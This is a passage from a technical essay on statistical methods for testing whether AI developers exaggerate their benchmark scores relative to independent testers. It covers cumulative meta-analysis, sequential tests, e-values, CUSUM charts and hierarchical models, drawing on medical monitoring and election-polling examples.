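The average bias, b, also has a different meaning in each analysis. In a fixed-effect analysis it is the exaggeration common to every release, while in a random-effects analysis it is the centre of a distribution, and few releases may be near it. With b at 1 and tau at 2, about 31% of releases would have a true gap below zero and 16% a true gap above 3 points. An average of 1 point could also come from one developer that exaggerates by 8 points and seven that are accurate. Epoch's comparison has one AI model per developer, so its pooled gap across eight companies can't show whether any one of them exaggerates. A statistical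 model with a separate level for each developer can estimate both the average gap and each developer's own, given several releases from each.

The average also depends on the weights. The chance error of a percentage shrinks as the score approaches 100%, so inverse-variance weighting gives the strongest models the most weight. Grok 4 has 21% of the weight, for example, while DeepSeek R1 has 8%. The strongest models also have the least room for exaggeration. Random-effects weights are more equal, which reduces this problem.

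The low Q suggests that Epoch's standard errors are too large for this purpose, and the lack of any z-value beyond ±1 was an earlier sign of this. Without Mistral, Q is only 0.8. If the standard errors were right, Q would average 6 by chance alone and would be this low less than 1% of the time. An analyst can instead estimate the noise from the scatter of the gaps. The seven remaining gaps have a plain average of 1.14 points and a standard deviation of 1.0, so the standard error of the average is 0.38. A t-test, which allows for the small number of gaps, then gives a p-value of 0.02 and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1 points.

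The same seven gaps are therefore insignificant by one reasonable method and significant by another. The t-test probably estimates the noise better, but its result is fragile, since the p-value is 0.29 with Mistral included. Seven values can also lie close together by luck, and the interval includes average gaps below a half-point tolerance. A one-point offset in Epoch's own scores would also explain the result.

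### Looking after every release

Each update to a cumulative meta-analysis adds another chance of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the false-positive rates for repeated two-sided tests at the 5% level, and the stricter threshold each test needs to keep the overall rate at 5%. The figures assume that equal amounts of data arrive between tests.

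| Number of tests | Overall false-positive rate | p-value needed at each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) traces the figure for five tests to a 1969 paper by Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025), McPherson later gave the figure for ten tests, nearly 20%, in a two-page note that ordinary doctors could follow.

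Ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The rate is lower for pooled data because each test reuses the data from earlier ones, so their results tend to agree. But it keeps rising as tests are added. Pocock's table gives 37% for 100 tests and 53% for 1,000, and an analyst who never stops testing will eventually find bias even if the industry reports honestly.

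The stricter thresholds solve this only if the analyst fixes the number of tests beforehand. Pocock's example is a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses of two drug combinations. The last analysis gave a p-value of about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single test but did not meet the 0.016 threshold. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. An analyst who plans to test developers' gaps ten times would need a pooled gap of 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96.

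### Trial sequential analysis

Trial sequential analysis, which researchers at the Copenhagen Trial Unit developed into a widely used program, spreads the 5% allowance for false positives unevenly over time. The analyst first calculates the required information size, the amount of data needed to detect an effect of a chosen size with a chosen power. For a bias of b points, 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the required information is

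Σwᵢ = (1.96 + 0.84)² / b² = 7.85 / b²

Each update then counts as an interim analysis on the way to this total. The significance threshold is very strict at first and loosens as information accumulates. According to Wetterslev and colleagues, the p-value must be below 0.003 at the halfway point, and the cutoff reaches roughly the usual 0.05 only at the end. A second set of thresholds, the futility boundaries, shows when the data make the chosen effect unlikely.

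If the true effects vary, the analyst multiplies the required information by the ratio of the random-effects variance to the fixed-effect variance. With s = 2.7 and tau = 2, that ratio is (7.29 + 4)/7.29, so the requirement rises by 55%.

Wetterslev and colleagues illustrate the method with the cooling of unconscious patients after cardiac arrest. Four trials together suggested that cooling to 33–34 °C reduced the risk of death by 17%, with a p-value of 0.05, and international guidelines recommended it for ten years. Under trial sequential analysis, the evidence would have been inconclusive, because the four trials had less than half the required number of patients. The adjusted interval ran from a 37% reduction in risk to a 12% increase. With a fifth trial included, the pooled effect was no longer significant and the analysis had reached the futility boundary.

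One weakness is that the required number of patients can change with each new trial. In the same example, the fifth trial increased it from 977 to 2,040 by raising the estimate of heterogeneity. Wetterslev and colleagues accept this criticism but think a moving target is better than none.

A more serious criticism is that the thresholds depend on a guess about the size of the effect. The eight Epoch rows have an information of 1.20. This is 15% of the information required to detect a bias of 1 point, and a first look now would need a pooled gap of about 5.6 standard errors. For a bias of 2 points, the same rows provide 61% of the requirement, and a gap of 2.6 standard errors is enough. An analyst who chooses the effect size after seeing the gaps can therefore make a finding of bias much easier or harder.

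Medical researchers often do not document this choice. Riberholt, Olsen and colleagues (2024) examined 624 trial sequential analyses in *Major mistakes or errors in the use of trial sequential analysis*. The analysis was planned in the protocol for only half of the systematic reviews. Among analyses of outcomes measured on a scale, 68% did not report the smallest difference that would matter, the counterpart of b.

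Cochrane's *Review of approaches to cumulative meta-analyses for systematic reviews* (2017) records other objections. The statistician Julian Higgins argued that such methods encourage people to sort results into "significant" and "not significant" when they should look at the estimate and its interval. He also thought stopping rules were inappropriate for a meta-analysis, because its author usually doesn't decide whether more trials are run. Another participant advised against using the methods with fewer than five studies, which are too few to estimate heterogeneity. Wetterslev and colleagues reply that meta-analyses do affect later research. They cite evidence that Cochrane reviewers are 57% more likely to update a meta-analysis when its result is not significant.

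The planned maximum is a particular problem for model releases because developers will keep releasing models, whereas a clinical question usually has an end. Once the analysis reaches the required amount of information, it has used up its allowance for false positives, so there is no valid threshold for testing the next release.

### Checks that follow a suspicious result

Both corrections also assume that the results so far do not influence which studies come next. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) describes what happens when they do. In its "Gold Rush" example, a treatment has no effect, but researchers always run another study after a significant positive result and never after a significant negative one. After an insignificant result, they run another study 10% of the time if the result came from the first study and 2% of the time if it came from a later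 one. Meta-analysts then test only the series that grew long enough. The false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test is 10% for series of two studies, 23% for three, 40% for four and 53% for five.

These probabilities are deliberately extreme, but accumulation bias occurs whenever results affect whether a series continues. It can occur even when researchers publish every study, unlike publication bias, where they hide disappointing ones. Each new study is a fair sample once someone has decided to run it, but earlier results affect which series exist. Subtracting the average bias would not repair the test, because the selection also changes the shape of the distribution. In the series of three studies, the shift in the average alone would give a false-positive rate of 18%, but the actual rate is 23%.

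Independent testers with limited budgets have good reason to do something similar. Suppose a tester measures one gap for an honest developer, with s at 2.7, and measures another release only if the first gap is above 2.7 points. This happens 16% of the time. In those cases, the first gap averages 4.1 points although the true gap is zero. The second averages zero, so the two together average 2.1. A one-sided test on the pooled pair then wrongly indicates bias nearly one time in four.

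A simple remedy is to treat the suspicious result only as a reason to investigate, and then run the test on the follow-up data alone. This restores the 5% rate but discards the first measurement. The tester can also fix the schedule of checks in advance, so that every developer's releases get the same attention regardless of earlier results.

Results can also influence when a meta-analysis is done. Seidler and colleagues note that a meta-analysis may coincide with the publication of striking results. Someone who decided to pool Epoch's eight gaps because six were positive would have this problem, even though Epoch did not select the models for their gaps.

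Accumulation bias can also hide a real effect. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a third trial run only because the first two had conflicting results. If the treatment works, every such series includes a trial that missed the effect. Similarly, if outsiders stop checking a developer once two large gaps have convinced them, only series with a small early gap will continue.

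### ALL-IN intervals

ALL-IN (Anytime Live and Leading INterim) meta-analysis uses e-values, measures of evidence that an analyst can multiply from one study to the next without losing the guarantee against false positives. In its simplest form, the pooled estimate is the same inverse-variance average as in an ordinary meta-analysis, but the interval extends about 3.04 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. At least 95% of the time, every interval in the sequence contains the true value, however many updates there are. This guarantee holds regardless of why a series continued or stopped, even if the analyst doesn't know the reason.

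The original paper, *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021), explains the difference in terms of betting. In a conventional test, researchers stake their whole allowance for false positives on one analysis, and adding more studies after it fails is "gambling while broke". In an ALL-IN analysis, they never lose the entire stake, so they can always add another study.

Researchers first used the method during the COVID-19 pandemic, to find out whether BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, protected healthcare workers from infection. They could not set a maximum amount of data in advance, because the number of infections depended on waves of the virus and on government restrictions. By the end of 2020 no trial had finished, but interim data from South Africa and the Netherlands were enough to conclude that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit.

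A later synthesis of seven trials gives a pooled hazard ratio of 0.98, meaning that vaccinated workers caught the virus at 98% of the rate of the others. The standard error on the logarithmic scale is 0.084. The ALL-IN interval is 0.76 to 1.27, compared with 0.83 to 1.16 for a conventional interval. Five of the seven trials stopped recruiting early, and disappointing results may have contributed to those decisions. That would make a conventional interval unreliable, but ter Schure and colleagues point out that the ALL-IN interval is valid either way.

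For the eight Epoch rows, the interval widens from (−1.1, +2.5) points to (−2.1, +3.4) points. Even this may be too narrow, because the multiplier is much larger than 3 until a reasonable amount of evidence has accumulated, and only then falls to about 3. The analyst's guess about the smallest effect of interest determines how much evidence is reasonable. A poor guess only makes these intervals wider than necessary, whereas in trial sequential analysis it can mislead readers about the strength of the evidence.

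The guarantee covers only a single series, so someone who watches eight developers separately and reports only the most suspicious one has eight chances of a false alarm. It also does not help if testers leave out checks that found nothing, or if their own scores are consistently too low.

The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the information, so an ALL-IN interval needs (3.04/1.96)², or about 2.4 times as much information to be as narrow as a conventional one. An analyst would need about 19 releases to match the present conventional interval for Epoch's eight. This can delay a conclusion. In 1973 the pooled effect of streptokinase was about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so an interval extending 3.04 standard errors on either side would still have included zero. On average, the extra information needed is less than the factor of 2.4 suggests, because an analyst who may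 stop at any time can often stop early when the effect is large.

ter Schure and colleagues also describe a case in which the price is not worth paying. Five trials of tecovirimat, a drug for mpox, started under a common protocol without knowing one another's results. The outbreak then subsided, and further trials became unlikely. The set was closed and earlier results had not shaped it, so a conventional interval was valid and a wider one would only have wasted information.

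Epoch's eight gaps are close to that case if someone pools them once, under rules chosen without regard to the gaps. The usual 1.96 is then appropriate, but not if the analyst adds each new release to the eight and looks at the pooled result again.

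## Testing after every release: sequential tests and e-values

A sequential test lets an analyst check the results after every release without exceeding the chosen false-positive rate. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the classic one during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the US Navy had told Captain G. S. Schuyler to use a test with a fixed number of observations. Schuyler suspected that better procedures existed and told Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, who took the problem to Wald.

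### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test compares two exact claims. Here they are that the average bias b is zero and that it equals some chosen size δ, such as 2 points. After each release, the analyst calculates how much more probable the measured gap is under the claim of bias than under the claim of no bias. This number is the likelihood ratio. If chance errors follow a normal distribution, the two probabilities are proportional to exp(−(g − δ)²/2s²) and exp(−g²/2s²). The g² terms cancel in the division, and the logarithm of the ratio is

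ℓ = (δg − δ²/2) / s²

ℓ is positive when the gap is larger than δ/2 and negative when it is smaller. With δ at 2 and s at 2.7, a gap of +3 adds 0.55 to the evidence for bias, while a gap of zero subtracts 0.27. Precise measurements count for more because s² is in the denominator.

The logarithms from independent releases add up to a running total, L. After each observation, as Lauritzen (2004), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, explains, the analyst can accept the null hypothesis, reject it or wait for more data. Two boundaries determine the choice. If α is the false-positive rate and β is the acceptable probability of missing a bias of size δ, Wald's approximate boundaries are

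upper boundary = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower boundary = ln(β/(1 − α))

For a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the analyst reports bias if L reaches 2.77, reports no bias if L falls to −1.56, and otherwise waits for the next release. Unlike trial sequential analysis, the test needs no planned maximum amount of data.

On the eight rows of Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison, taken from oldest to newest, a test for a 1-point bias ends with L at 0.20 and a test for a 2-point bias ends with L at −0.81, so neither reaches a decision. A test for a 5-point bias would have stopped at the first release in favour of no bias, because the Mistral gap of −2.7 alone contributes −3.6 to L. That is a poor basis for a conclusion, since Mistral did not report the score in question. Without that row, the test stops at Qwen 3, the third remaining release, again in favour of no bias.

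But "no bias" here means only that a bias of zero fits the gaps better than a bias of 5 points. A developer that always added 1 point would usually get the same verdict. Stopping the test is also a problem when developers keep releasing models, because a company that reported accurately for its first five releases may exaggerate its scores for the sixth.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

Later methods keep Wald's likelihood ratio and drop the lower boundary. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains that the analyst then needs no stopping rule and can continue testing as long as the null hypothesis has not been rejected. The basic tool is the e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

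The likelihood ratio for one release, e = exp(ℓ), is an e-value. Its average for an honest developer is the ratio at each possible gap multiplied by the probability density of that gap under the null hypothesis, integrated over all gaps. The null density is also the ratio's denominator, so it cancels and leaves the density under the claim of bias. Any density integrates to 1, so the average is exactly 1. With δ at 2 and s at 2.7, an honest developer's release gives an e-value below 1 about 64% of the time, and occasional large values bring the average up to 1.

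The analyst multiplies the e-values as releases arrive. If each has an expected value of 1 given everything that came before, the expected value of the next product is always the present product. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, and a test martingale is one that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that large values of a test martingale are rare. If M is the running product, Ville's inequality is

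P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. To see why, suppose the null hypothesis is true and an analyst stops as soon as the product reaches 20, or at some distant final release if it never does. The analyst decides when to stop using only the results so far, so the expected product at that point is still 1. Let q be the probability of reaching 20. Those cases contribute at least 20q to the expected value, and the others contribute at least zero. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. This holds however distant the final release is, so the number of looks doesn't matter.

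Wald obtained the same bound for likelihood ratios in 1945, according to *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) allows an analyst to stop for any reason that doesn't depend on future data, such as reaching 20, running out of money or having a boss end the project.

This freedom reduces power somewhat. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated a trial with 20 interim looks. Repeated testing without correction gave false-positive rates of 13–15%. Among the methods that control this rate, one that adjusts its thresholds to a planned schedule detected the real effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for e-values. When the data were monitored continuously, e-values detected the effect more often than the planned method. Outsiders don't control the schedule of model releases, so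 the planned method's advantage would be hard to obtain.

### Betting against honest reporting

The running product can be read as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that developers' scores are unbiased. Before each release, the gambler stakes everything on a ticket that pays e dollars for each dollar staked. If the claim is true, the ticket's expected payout equals its price, so no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the claim is false, a gambler with a good idea of the bias can expect the money to grow.

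The table shows three bettors across the Epoch rows. One bets on a bias of 1 point, one on 2 and one on 5, and all use Epoch's standard errors.

| Release | Gap g | Payout per $1 staked on a 1-point bias | Wealth, betting on 1 point | Wealth, betting on 2 points | Wealth, betting on 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2407 | −2.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.2 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.0076 |
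| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.8 | 1.34 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.0092 |
| Qwen 3 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.0022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.6 | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.0011 |
| Grok 4 | +0.5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.000091 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +1.7 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 0.000062 |
| GPT-5 | +1.2 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.000016 |

After eight releases, the 1-point bettor has $1.22, the 2-point bettor has 45 cents and the 5-point bettor has lost almost everything. The data barely distinguish a 1-point bias from none. Without the Mistral row, the three would have $1.89, $1.23 and $0.0006, so even the 1-point bettor would be far from $20.

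The last bettor's ruin is also strong evidence against a large bias. Sokolova and Sokolov describe a reciprocal test, which bets in the opposite direction. Someone who bet on no bias and against a bias of 5 points or more would have turned $1 into about $62,000, or $1,700 without Mistral. Large exaggeration is therefore very unlikely to be the norm on GPQA Diamond. A $1 bet against a bias of at least 3 points would have grown to $20 with Mistral but only $3.60 without it.

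All these sums depend heavily on s. The scatter of the seven gaps other than Mistral's suggests chance errors of about 1 point, well below Epoch's average of 2.7. If s were 1 for each of those seven releases, the 1-point bettor would have $90 and the test would signal bias. But the test's guarantee no longer holds if the analyst chooses s by looking at the gaps. If the analyst assumes an s of 1 when the true value is 2.7, the bettor's expected payout on a single honest release is about $23 per dollar, so a large payout would not be evidence of bias. Assuming an s that is too large only makes the test more cautious.

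Heterogeneity causes a similar problem. Suppose the true gaps average zero but vary from release to release with a tau of 2 points. If a bettor bets on a 2-point bias and allows only for the chance error of 2.7 points, each release has an expected payout of $1.16 per dollar. After 20 releases, a starting dollar has an expected value of about $20, even though the average bias is zero. Replacing s² with s² + tau² in the formula for ℓ corrects this, with tau chosen in advance and preferably on the high side.

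### Betting against a tolerance

The bets so far are against a bias of exactly zero, with no tolerance. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration used something like a tolerance for COVID-19 vaccines when it wanted evidence that efficacy was above 30%, rather than just above zero. Ter Schure and Grünwald recast that standard as a bet.

If a vaccine had 30% efficacy, 41% of infections in a trial with equal groups would occur in the vaccinated group. A bettor who expects 50% efficacy stakes a third of the money on the next infection occurring in the vaccinated group and two thirds on the placebo group. At fair odds for the 30% claim, each infection in the placebo group multiplies the money by 1.13, and each one in the vaccinated group multiplies it by 0.81. The Pfizer–BioNTech trial had 162 infections in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, which would have turned €1 into about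 €118 million. CureVac's trial had 145 and 83, which would have turned €1 into €1.84. The bettor could still stake that money on another trial.

For reporting bias with a tolerance of c points, the e-value for one release becomes

e = exp[(δ − c)(g − (δ + c)/2) / s²]

If the true average gap is b, the expected payout is exp[(δ − c)(b − c)/s²]. This is 1 when b equals the tolerance c and less than 1 when b is smaller, so a single bet tests the whole range of biases up to the tolerance, including negative ones. With a tolerance of half a point, the 1-point bettor on the Epoch rows finishes with 95 cents instead of $1.22, and the 2-point bettor finishes with 35 cents.

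The tolerance matters most when a gap is large. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was 10 points, with a standard error of 3. A bet on a 5-point bias against a claim of exactly zero would have turned $1 into $64 on that release alone. A half-point tolerance would have reduced this to about $38, still enough to signal bias, while a 3-point tolerance would have reduced it to $3.80. Different settings may explain the gap, so a half-point tolerance is hard to defend when the two parties' settings are unknown, even on GPQA Diamond. The right tolerance may also change whenever the test method does.

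### The size of the bet

The false-positive guarantee holds whatever size of bias the bettor expects, but power depends on getting it roughly right. With a tolerance of zero, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

(δb − δ²/2) / s²

per release. This is highest when δ equals the true bias, falls to zero when δ is twice the true bias, and is negative beyond that. If developers exaggerate by 1 point and s is 2.7, a bettor on 1 point typically gains about 7% per release, so it takes dozens of releases to reach $20. A bettor on 2 points goes nowhere, and one on 5 points typically loses 64% per release, even though developers really are exaggerating.

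Betting on too small a bias is less dangerous than betting on too large a one. If the true bias is 5 points, a bettor who bets on 1 point nearly doubles their money with each typical release. The ideal bet would multiply it by 5.6, but either bet eventually makes a lot of money.

An analyst who doesn't know the size can split the money between several bets before seeing any results. The total wealth is the average of the bets' separate products, weighted by their original shares. If the analyst puts a third of the money on each of 1, 2 and 5 points, the total is always at least a third of what the best bet would have earned with all the money. If every measured gap is exactly 5 points, the 5-point bet alone passes $20 at the second release, the mixture at the third, and the 1-point bet alone at the fifth. On the Epoch rows, the mixture ends with 55 cents, nearly all of it from the 1-point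 and 2-point bets.

Ramdas and colleagues compare this method to a Bayes factor, the number by which a Bayesian analyst multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is a single exact claim, the two calculations give the same result. The weights don't have to express anyone's beliefs, though, and poor weights reduce only the test's power.

The bettor can instead estimate the size from earlier releases. Before each new gap arrives, the bettor sets δ to the pooled estimate so far, or makes no bet if that estimate is negative. The bet is still fair because the bettor fixes it before the gap is known. On the Epoch rows, this bettor would have made no bet on the first four releases and finished with $1.23, about the same as the 1-point bettor, without having to guess a size.

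### Combining several developers

Each Epoch row belongs to a different developer, so the products in the table combine e-values for eight companies. Multiplying these e-values tests the claim that none of the developers is biased. A product above 20 is evidence that at least one is, but it doesn't identify which.

Averaging the developers' e-values tests the same claim as multiplying them but can give a different result. Suppose that seven developers each have a product of 0.5 after several releases and the eighth has 400. Multiplying these gives only about 3, because the seven values below 1 cancel most of the eighth. Their average is about 50, which signals bias. If all eight developers have a product of 2, multiplying gives 256 and averaging gives 2. Multiplication is therefore better at detecting a slight bias shared by the whole industry, while averaging is better at detecting a serious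 bias at one developer. Before seeing the results, the analyst must choose one method or set the weights for a weighted average of the two.

Averaging also works better than multiplying when the gaps are not independent, which is likely if a tester uses the same questions and software for every company. In the extreme case, all eight gaps contain the same chance error. With s at 2.7 and bets on 2 points, the product would pass 20 whenever that error was above 2.4 points, which would happen to honest developers 19% of the time. The average of eight identical e-values equals each of them, so its false-positive rate stays within 5%.

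Ramdas and colleagues note that an average of e-values is also an e-value, no matter how strongly the e-values depend on one another. If the analyst checks the average repeatedly, each developer's next bet must also be fair given everything the analyst has already seen, including the other developers' results. Averaging does not correct a steady offset in the tester's scores.

In the example with one product of 400, the average doesn't justify naming the eighth developer as biased, because its 5% guarantee covers only the claim that no developer is biased.

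### Bristol and Harold Shipman

Researchers have used Wald's test to study when statistics could have revealed dangerous medical care. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied it retrospectively to three sets of records. The first covered babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. The second covered patients aged 65 and over treated by Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them. The third covered adult patients of a team of heart surgeons in London.

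A raw count of deaths would be unfair to a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients, so the test compares each outcome with the risk the patient faced. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* gives a formula for the score. If p is a patient's expected probability of death and R is the factor by which the odds of death rise in the change the test is designed to detect, a death adds ln[R/(1 − p + Rp)] to the score and a survival adds ln[1/(1 − p + Rp)]. With R at 2, the death of a patient with a 10% risk adds 0.60, but the death of one with a 50% risk adds only 0.29. When the test is applied to an AI developer, the independent tester's score takes the place of the expected risk.

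In the Bristol records, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published, giving investigators a comparison. The London surgeons showed no significant deviation from expected performance. For Shipman, the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group, which is thirteen years or one year before his arrest in 1998.

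*Learning from Data* (Spiegelhalter, 2019) shows Shipman's record against three pairs of boundaries, with α and β both set to 1%, then one in 10,000, then one in a million. The upper boundaries correspond to likelihood ratios of about 99, 10,000 and a million. Such strict limits make sense when a false alarm could lead to a murder investigation. For older women, the alarm would have come in 1985, after 40 deaths. The public inquiry later identified 215 definite victims and 45 probable ones.

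The early date is hypothetical because, as Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) point out in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, nobody had data on individual family doctors' death rates. Bias in AI developers' scores is also much harder to detect than Shipman's killings. According to Plus, a mathematics magazine, Shipman's patients had about 10 more deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s, which shifted the yearly result by 1.7 standard deviations. In 1998, with nearly 40 excess deaths, the shift was 6.6. When s is 2.7, a reporting bias of 1 point is a shift of only 0.37 standard deviations. Since evidence grows with the square of the shift, one year of Shipman's records from the early 1990s gave about as much evidence as 21 releases from a developer with that bias.

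### Cumulative-sum charts

Wald's test and the running product are both slow to detect a change that comes late. Suppose a developer's measured gaps are zero for ten releases and 3 points from then on. With s at 2.7 and a bet on 3 points, each of the first ten releases subtracts 0.62 from the logarithm of the bettor's wealth, leaving a fifth of a cent. Each later release adds 0.62, so the bettor needs 15 of them to reach $20, ten of them only to recover the earlier losses.

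A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + ℓₖ)

Here Cₖ is the total after release k and ℓₖ is the log-likelihood ratio for that release. Accurate releases can't push the total below zero, so it is still at zero when the exaggeration begins. With the alarm threshold set at the logarithm of 20, or 3.0, the chart signals after five exaggerated releases instead of 15.

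Because the chart restarts each time it returns to zero, it will eventually signal bias in an honest developer if it runs for long enough. Ville's inequality no longer applies, so a threshold of 20 doesn't limit the lifetime false-positive rate to 5%. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the usual measure, the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm. It is calculated once for a process with nothing wrong and once for a process that has changed.

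In the example with a 3-point bias, a standard approximation gives an average wait of about 110 releases for a false alarm and about five for a true one when the threshold is 20. Raising the threshold to 100 increases these waits to about 580 and eight releases. An analyst watching ten developers at the lower threshold would expect a false alarm about once every 11 rounds of releases. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a closer look at the developer's methods.

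Researchers at Imperial College London tried such charts on deaths from 1993 to 1999 among the patients of 1,009 English family doctors. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjusting for patients' ages, and the researchers had little information on how ill the patients were, so they allowed for more variation between doctors, much as an analyst of gaps would add tau² to s². According to *Following Shipman*, 33 doctors crossed a threshold designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations, with a 97% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Spiegelhalter and Best show a version of the chart that flagged 12 doctors.

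Shipman was one of the 12. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. According to an estimate in evidence submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British public inquiry into deaths at a hospital, the chart would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. But the chart alone could not have shown whether a doctor was a murderer or just had elderly patients. Spiegelhalter and Best regard the charts as a screening tool that should lead to a cautious investigation in several stages.

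England later used sequential monitoring on a much larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) discusses monitoring more than 200,000 indicators simultaneously for excess deaths. It also describes what can happen when a regulator bases its expectations on too little data. The government set each hospital trust a target for reducing MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, based on the number of cases in a single year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases the year before, but happened to have only 23 in the baseline year. It then had 40, 41 and 38 in the next three years and missed its target each time. A developer could trigger an alarm in the same way if its expected gap came from one unusually low measurement.

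Chance can also make an alarm appear to have worked. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* found that the risk of death tended to fall after a hospital received an alert. But some alerts were probably due to random variation, and an unusually bad result is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. A developer's gaps would also tend to shrink after a false alarm, even if the developer had not changed its reporting.

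## Sharing information across developers: hierarchical Bayesian models

A CUSUM chart or a running product for one developer uses only that developer's releases, and outsiders may have checked only a handful of them. A hierarchical model estimates every developer's bias at once, so one developer's releases also inform the estimates for the others. In the Bayesian version, the analyst gives each unknown quantity a probability distribution, the prior, and then uses the data to update it to a new distribution, the posterior.

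### Six parts of a measured gap

The model treats each measured gap as a sum:

g = b + u + v + h + r + e

| Part | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b | Industry average | The average gap across developers, tests and testers |
| u | Developer effect | How far one developer's gaps usually lie above or below that average |
| v | Test effect | How far gaps on one test differ from those on others, for example because set-up matters more |
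| h | Tester effect | A tester's steady offset, such as CAISI's on SWE-bench Verified |
| r | Release deviation | Whatever is peculiar to one release |
| e | Chance error | Run-to-run and similar noise, with standard error s |

The four middle parts average zero, and each has its own spread. The standard deviation of u, η, measures how much developers differ from one another. The standard deviation of r, τ, measures only how much releases from the same developer differ, whereas in the random-effects averages τ also included differences between developers.

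A developer's average gap is b + u. Industry-wide exaggeration would raise b, while habitual exaggeration by one developer would raise that developer's u. But u can be positive without any bias, for example if a developer always uses an elaborate scaffold and documents it fully.

The data can separate two parts of a gap only if they vary separately. All eight of Epoch AI's gaps come from one test and one tester, so each gap includes the same sum of b, v and h, and the pooled gap of 0.66 points estimates that sum. The data also can't separate u from r, because each developer has only one release.

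A tester who checks only one developer causes the same difficulty. Suppose a new tester examines only Moonshot AI's models and finds gaps 6 points above the industry average. Adding 2 points to the tester effect and subtracting 2 from the developer effect leaves every prediction unchanged, so no number of further releases can show whether the tester or the developer is responsible. A Bayesian model will still produce separate estimates. If the priors give both effects the same spread, each estimate will be about 3 points, but that split comes entirely from the priors.

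Having two testers evaluate the same models partly solves this problem. CAISI's GPQA Diamond scores for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 average 1.65 points above Epoch's, which gives a first estimate of the difference between the two tester effects. It doesn't show which tester's scores are closer to what a fair test would give.

Overlap is also scarce. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, filling 10.3% of the possible combinations. Calculating a gap also requires an independent score, so a table of gaps would have even fewer entries.

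### What election polls show about anchors

Political scientists have the same problem with polling companies, whose methods can favour one party year after year. They call this steady error a house effect. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Jackman, 2005) estimated house effects for five companies in the 2004 Australian election, using 66 polls with more than 72,000 interviews. In the model, each poll result is the sum of true support on that day, the company's house effect and sampling error, and true support can change slightly from day to day.

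Differences between companies accounted for 41% of the variation in the results. An internet poll understated support for the governing Coalition by 5.7 points on average, and a mostly face-to-face poll by 4.9. The house effects of two of the three telephone polls were too small to distinguish from zero.

Jackman could estimate these errors only because the election gave the true figure, 52.74%. Without it, he writes, "the model unravels", because higher support with a lower house effect would explain the polls equally well. In a version written before the election, he had assumed that the companies were right on average. The election result contradicted this, since the five house effects averaged 2.8 points against the Coalition.

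For a benchmark score, no comparable true figure ever becomes known. An analyst who assumes that independent testers are right on average is making Jackman's earlier assumption, and any average error in the testers' results would be included entirely in b. Comparisons between developers are safer because a tester effect common to all of them cancels out. The closest substitute for a true figure would be results from a set of releases that an outsider tests with the developer's exact settings and a number of runs fixed in advance.

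Errors that all pollsters share are common. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections. All the polls came from the last three weeks of a campaign, so voters changing their minds should explain little of the error. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what the reported margins implied. Nominal 95% intervals contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls, 74% of gubernatorial polls and 88% of presidential polls.

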